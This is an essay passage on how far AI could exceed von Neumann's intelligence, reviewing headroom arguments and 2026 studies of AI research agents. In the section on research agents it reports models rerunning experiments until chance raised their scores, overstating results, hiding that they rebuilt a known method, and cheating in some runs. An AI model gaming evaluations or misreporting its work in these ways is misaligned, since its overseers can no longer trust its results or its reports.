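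How much of the work has to wait is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between fields. For AI research, Epoch AI has made a start by dividing the work of a leading company into more than sixty tasks. Its staff used their own judgment to rate each task from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. Such a list can at least show which tasks would hold up the others.

### From intelligence to power

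Von Neumann's own career is a small test of whether intelligence leads to power. Few scientists have had so much influence over weapons. Antikythera's *Interlude No Perfect Heroes or Villains* calls his work on early computers and his part in the nuclear arms race "inseparable". Halmos reports that he defended atomic bomb tests as early as 1946 and urged the government to develop the hydrogen bomb before Russia could. The government built it, and in 1955 he joined the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear program.

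Von Neumann's intelligence didn't always get him what he wanted. Halmos says that he "appeared at times to advocate preventive war with Russia", but the United States never started one. At the security hearings of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had opposed the crash program for the hydrogen bomb, von Neumann testified that Oppenheimer was loyal and not a security risk. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance anyway. Von Neumann did get his way on the hydrogen bomb, but other influential people, including Teller, also wanted it.

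This counts against the idea that anyone of his ability could talk a government into anything. But it is a single case, and Halmos's "appeared" leaves it unclear how seriously von Neumann pressed for war. He was also one man who depended on officials to act on his advice. A hundred thousand copies could run companies and design weapons as well as give advice, and they could work on one plan around the clock. They would still need money, equipment and access. Von Neumann's life can't settle whether they would get these, because that would depend on who owned the copies and how closely anyone watched them.

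### What AI research agents could do in 2026

AI companies are already trying to replace some of their researchers with software, so AI research offers an early test of the copies argument. Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would progress with a million AIs that each surpassed the best human AI researchers. They think the debate relies on weak data and that experiments would help most.

In one such experiment, Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) gave two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the whole job of inventing a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain,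 or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed down training. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

Newer models did better but still fell short, even though their training data probably described the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several poor results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. Von Neumann, by contrast, could take up another person's idea and extend it within weeks.

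Agents did much better in a study of narrower problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

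The comparison is tilted in the agents' favor because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. But the ability to make 150 attempts is much of the advantage that many copies are supposed to have. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. The study also bears on the objection about identical workers. The agents shared their results on a leaderboard and kept improving, and the variety of their ideas had no clear relation to how well they did. Giving them a human idea to start from didn't help either. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of runs and excluded it.

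The standard of comparison explains the difference between the two studies better than a lack of feedback does, since both gave the agents a score to improve. Chen and colleagues' agents had to beat untested proposals, while Owen and Bye's had to match an invention that people had already developed and published. Agents may do worse still where there is no score to improve. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to argue that most tests of AI researchers cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

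Current models can also do development work when the methods are known. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 15% in Owen and Bye's test, trained a smaller OpenAI model called Luna from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with humans making only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction.

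The tools are also improving quickly. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training program run faster using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This 1.8-fold speedup was on one task, with a person still involved throughout.

None of this yet amounts to a von Neumann who can take on any job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who disagreed about whether AI that improves AI would lead to an intelligence explosion.

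## Whether minds far more capable than von Neumann are possible

Many copies of von Neumann could transform the world even if nobody ever built a better mind than his. But many writers on AI risk also expect machines to far surpass him, and some of their critics reply that people like him were already close to the limit. This debate often mixes up two questions: how far von Neumann stood above the average person, which is about people, and how far above him a mind could go (the headroom), which is about physics and computing. Even if the headroom is large, the extra ability might be of little use in practice.

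### The village idiot, Einstein and the mouse

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they deal only with other humans in everyday life, so the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He drew a much longer line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He reasoned that the two men's brains have the same parts and differ by a few genetic "engine tweaks" at most, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

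They could both be right. Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, and Hofstadter may have been comparing what the two men could do. A small difference in design can make a big difference to results. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes that people differ little in reaction time, and that most can repeat between three and seven digits backwards. Yet small differences like these help determine who does cutting-edge research.

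For forecasting AI, the gap between an average person and Einstein is best measured by how much engineering work it takes to get a program from one level to the other. If it takes little, a program might equal an average person one day and Einstein the next. Scott Alexander once found this convincing, but in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) he described evidence against it from the researcher Katja Grace. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo.

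Alexander considered several explanations for why computers need decades to cross the gap in ability between people, which looks trivial compared with the gap between mice and humans. Grace's own explanation is that each generation picks up new harmful mutations, so people vary in ability even though their brains share a design. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't show how hard the machine would be to improve. Alexander thought harmful mutations might explain why people differ, but not why computers take so long to cross the gap.

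Or perhaps human brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander imagined a child whose powerful computer will run only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of blocks inside the game. A strong chess player would be someone who can use more of the brain's underlying computing power. But this explanation fits driving less well. Brains did evolve to recognize objects and move around them, yet self-driving cars had also stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. They might have been there because they were far better than people at some parts of driving and far worse at others. Alexander agreed that this happens, but was surprised that the average fell inside the human range so often.

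He was left with the possibility that the human range really is enormous. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. As rough support he cited brain volumes, which ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters in a sample of 46 men, against 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. He thought the spread among the men about equaled the gap between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee, though the spread is 450 cubic centimeters and the gap is at least 550. He also saw that AI would take a long time to cross a wide human range, but that if evolution produced this range so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once a basic design works.

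AI has since crossed the human range in mathematics at a speed between the two predictions, much faster than in chess but not overnight. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), Gautam Mukunda points out that OpenAI took three years to go from models that were good at grade-school mathematics to a solution of the Navier-Stokes problem. That problem concerns the equations of fluid flow, a field von Neumann worked in, and mathematicians had failed to solve it since the 1930s.

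### What an IQ of 195 would mean

IQ points are a poor measure of how far a mind could surpass von Neumann's, because IQ ranks people against each other. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, and they use the bell curve to convert a person's rank into a score. The top person among 8 billion has a rank of one in 8 billion, which falls about 6.33 standard deviations above the average on the bell curve. That gives a score of 100 + 15 × 6.33, or about 195, without anyone having to test the person. In 1950, when about 2.5 billion people were alive, the top score would have been about 192. The three-point difference comes entirely from the size of the population.

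If the top-ranked person became a thousand times as capable overnight, their IQ score would still be 195, because the score depends only on rank. So 195 isn't a ceiling on intelligence, and nobody can use it to work out how far away the ceiling is. Even if von Neumann was the best of a very large sample, his ability would show how much humans vary, but not how capable a mind can be.

Chess programs have shown that the best human player was far from perfect play, even though people had studied the game for centuries. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, a leading program of 2016 rated 3358. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)), or 0.94 points per game. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

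### Limits that apply only to brains

Von Neumann's brain had to fit through a birth canal, run on the food he ate and avoid overheating. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay answering skeptics of AI risk, explains why it is hard to improve such a brain. A larger brain uses more energy, and its regions are farther apart, which delays signals because nerve fibers are slow. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons would shorten the distances, but human neurons are already close to the size at which random openings of the ion channels in their membranes would make them fire by mistake.

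Engineers can give a machine far more power and faster signals than a brain has. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data center can use millions of times as much. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at roughly 100 meters per second, while light in an optical cable travels about two million times as fast. One reader of the economics site Econlib (2013) objected that a brain works at the level of single molecules, with an energy efficiency that silicon can't approach. That could make a superhuman machine expensive to run, but engineers could still build one.

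Human brains also did not evolve to do mathematics. Yudkowsky joked that humans are adapted to hunt deer and then argue for a larger share of the meat, and he compared Einstein's success in physics to building the fastest car ever made of Jello. Most people have to concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, while a pocket calculator does it instantly.

Another Econlib reader, who signed as Carl, pointed out that nobody has every gene variant that raises intelligence, and that someone who did would be well beyond the smartest person ever observed. As a simplified example, suppose 10,000 genes affect intelligence, and each is equally likely to come in a good version, which adds one unit of ability, or a bad version, which subtracts one. In most people the gains and losses nearly cancel, and the standard deviation is √10,000, or 100 units. A person with every good version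 would be 10,000 units, or 100 standard deviations, above average.

Alexander reports that the physicist Stephen Hsu arrived at the same figure, 100 standard deviations, for what genetic engineering could achieve in principle. Alexander was wary of it, comparing it to a food supplement that makes people five light years tall. He is right to be wary, because genetic effects that add up within the normal range may not keep adding up far outside it, and a baby with a larger head would still have to fit through the birth canal. But even a tenth of Hsu's figure would be 10 standard deviations above average, compared with 6.3 for the most intelligent person alive.

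Some people also argue that humans were probably only just intelligent enough to build cities, because they did it within a few thousand years of taking up farming, which is almost no time for evolution.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because farming may have had to wait for a stable climate and not for cleverer people.

### Whether people are already near the top

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in the free-lunches essay, asked about the limit of intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He gave no direct evidence that we are, but others have tried to.

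One argument against such minds is that people can already learn anything. With enough time and paper, a person can carry out any procedure that a computer can, while no amount of time would teach a chimpanzee what a proof is. On this view, humans became universal learners when they diverged from apes, and a superintelligence could improve on them only in speed and memory. But nobody has unlimited time. Gwern remarks that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might come to understand human civilization, but that no such ant will ever exist. The argument also applies to a person with an IQ of 80, who can follow written instructions too. Being a universal learner doesn't make that person as capable as von Neumann, so it may not rule out minds more capable than his.

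Speed alone would make a large difference. A mind identical to von Neumann's but a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

Other skeptics appeal to the difficulty of the problems themselves. The known exact methods for some problems take twice as long with each added item, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. The writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to the design of minds. If the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence wanted, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as those makers, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and so produce an AI 100% as intelligent as itself.

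Gwern's broader reply is that the worst case rarely matters. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem, but people have solved it exactly for a set of 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the best possible. An agent can also use more computers or change the problem. These replies seem enough to defeat the general argument, though some problems, such as breaking a good code, may remain too hard for any mind to solve.

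Erik Hoel, who doubted the stories about von Neumann's memory, has argued that abilities trade off, so a mind can't improve at one thing without getting worse at another. He pointed to savants, who excel at one skill but struggle with others. The free-lunches essay responds that in most people mental abilities rise and fall together, and that a machine could give up things that a body needs but that aren't needed for thinking.

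Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses a mathematical measure of intelligence that runs from 0 to 1. It averages how well an agent achieves its goals across all possible environments, with more weight on simple ones. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, so intelligence has an upper limit on this measure. No real computer can run AIXI, but better machines could keep getting closer to its score.

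An upper limit on intelligence could still be far above human ability. An ordinary adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but people are nowhere near perfect play in chess, though it exists in theory. Hutter also shows that the choice of scale affects how large an improvement looks. If *I* is the score, a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 looks small, but on the scale 1/(1 − *I*) it is a rise from 10 to 100. He prefers the original scale, though he adds that a tiny lead on it might decide which of two agents survives. On whether humans are already near the limit, he wrote, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either."

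The economist Bryan Caplan objected to the whole style of argument on Econlib. He said that we learn more from observation than from imagination, that intelligent people don't make themselves more intelligent, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes always level off. Readers replied that people can't edit their own brains but engineers can edit software, and that a process can level off far above the human range. Caplan's objection is a reasonable caution about runaway self-improvement, but it is a much weaker argument against the possibility of minds far more capable than von Neumann's, since humans could build a better mind without that mind improving itself.

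### What the extra ability would buy

Mukunda objects that intelligence needs feedback from the world, and that people apply it first to problems where feedback is quick and clear, which leaves the problems where it helps less. He quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who said in 1975 that second-rate physicists had once found it easy to do first-rate work, and that first-rate physicists now struggled to do second-rate work. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Intelligence also needs industrial support. The Los Alamos laboratory, which von Neumann advised, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

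The cost shares don't measure what the scientists contributed, since the plants would have been useless without a working design. But Mukunda is right that a superintelligence would still have to wait for cancer patients to respond to treatment. His strongest example may be particle physics, which has plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them.

Diminishing returns can still add up to a large advantage. Gwern gives the example of animal brains, where a mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat does not seem eleven times as good as a mouse at anything obvious, yet humans took over the planet. Small advantages also matter more in competition, where a trader who earns an extra 1% a year can become very rich. Mukunda himself mentions a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden that assumes diminishing returns and still gives roughly 60%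 odds that fully automated AI research would make three years of progress in one.

### Proofs and research judgment in 2026

AI has now surpassed every human mathematician on at least some problems. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Mukunda notes that OpenAI's models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem in 88 hours in September.

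These results are strong evidence against a ceiling at the human level in mathematics, though the Riemann proof was joint work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof also shows how little "given enough time" can mean in practice. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at 20 a day would take 34 years.

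The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks proving theorems is the wrong test. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he contrasts Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas changed algebra. Klainerman sees no evidence that AI can invent concepts like those. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years AI will propose superhuman definitions and conjectures as well as proofs.

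AI's record on research judgment is mixed. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other humans. On 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. The test also treats the researchers' judgments as correct, so a model with better judgment would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Nothing suggests that this explains Fable 5's low score, but it means the test could not detect superhuman judgment.

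Models do much better when experiments can correct them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and let them design one experiment after another, while a separate program wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less computing, though with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, and at about a thirtieth of the cost. This fits Mukunda's claim about feedback, although he didn't expect AI to keep getting more powerful.

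### Does "von Neumann-level" still name one point?

Von Neumann was famous for learning new subjects quickly, and AI systems are getting better at that too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model learned unfamiliar games in as few moves as people, or fewer. Those people didn't have von Neumann's ability, and a game involves much less learning than a field like meteorology. AI abilities also look very uneven, even allowing for differences between the models tested. Claude helped to find a proof that no human mathematician had been able to find, and GPT-6 Astra is about as good as ordinary people at new games, but Claude Fable 5 did little better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

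Averaging such abilities doesn't produce a meaningful overall level. Suppose a system were ten times as good as von Neumann at proving theorems and half as good at choosing which ones to prove. The average is 5.25 times von Neumann's level, but poor choices could waste most of the system's skill if it picks its own problems, while the weakness hardly matters if a mathematician like Alpöge picks them. Whether the system is "von Neumann-level" therefore depends on the job and on who is working with it.

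Von Neumann's name made sense as a label for a person's intelligence because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who learned physics as fast as he did would probably also be good at judging a research plan. A machine's abilities can't safely be assumed to go together in the same way. A forecaster who uses his name would do better to say which of his abilities the system must match, and whether it must match them all at once, as Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine required.
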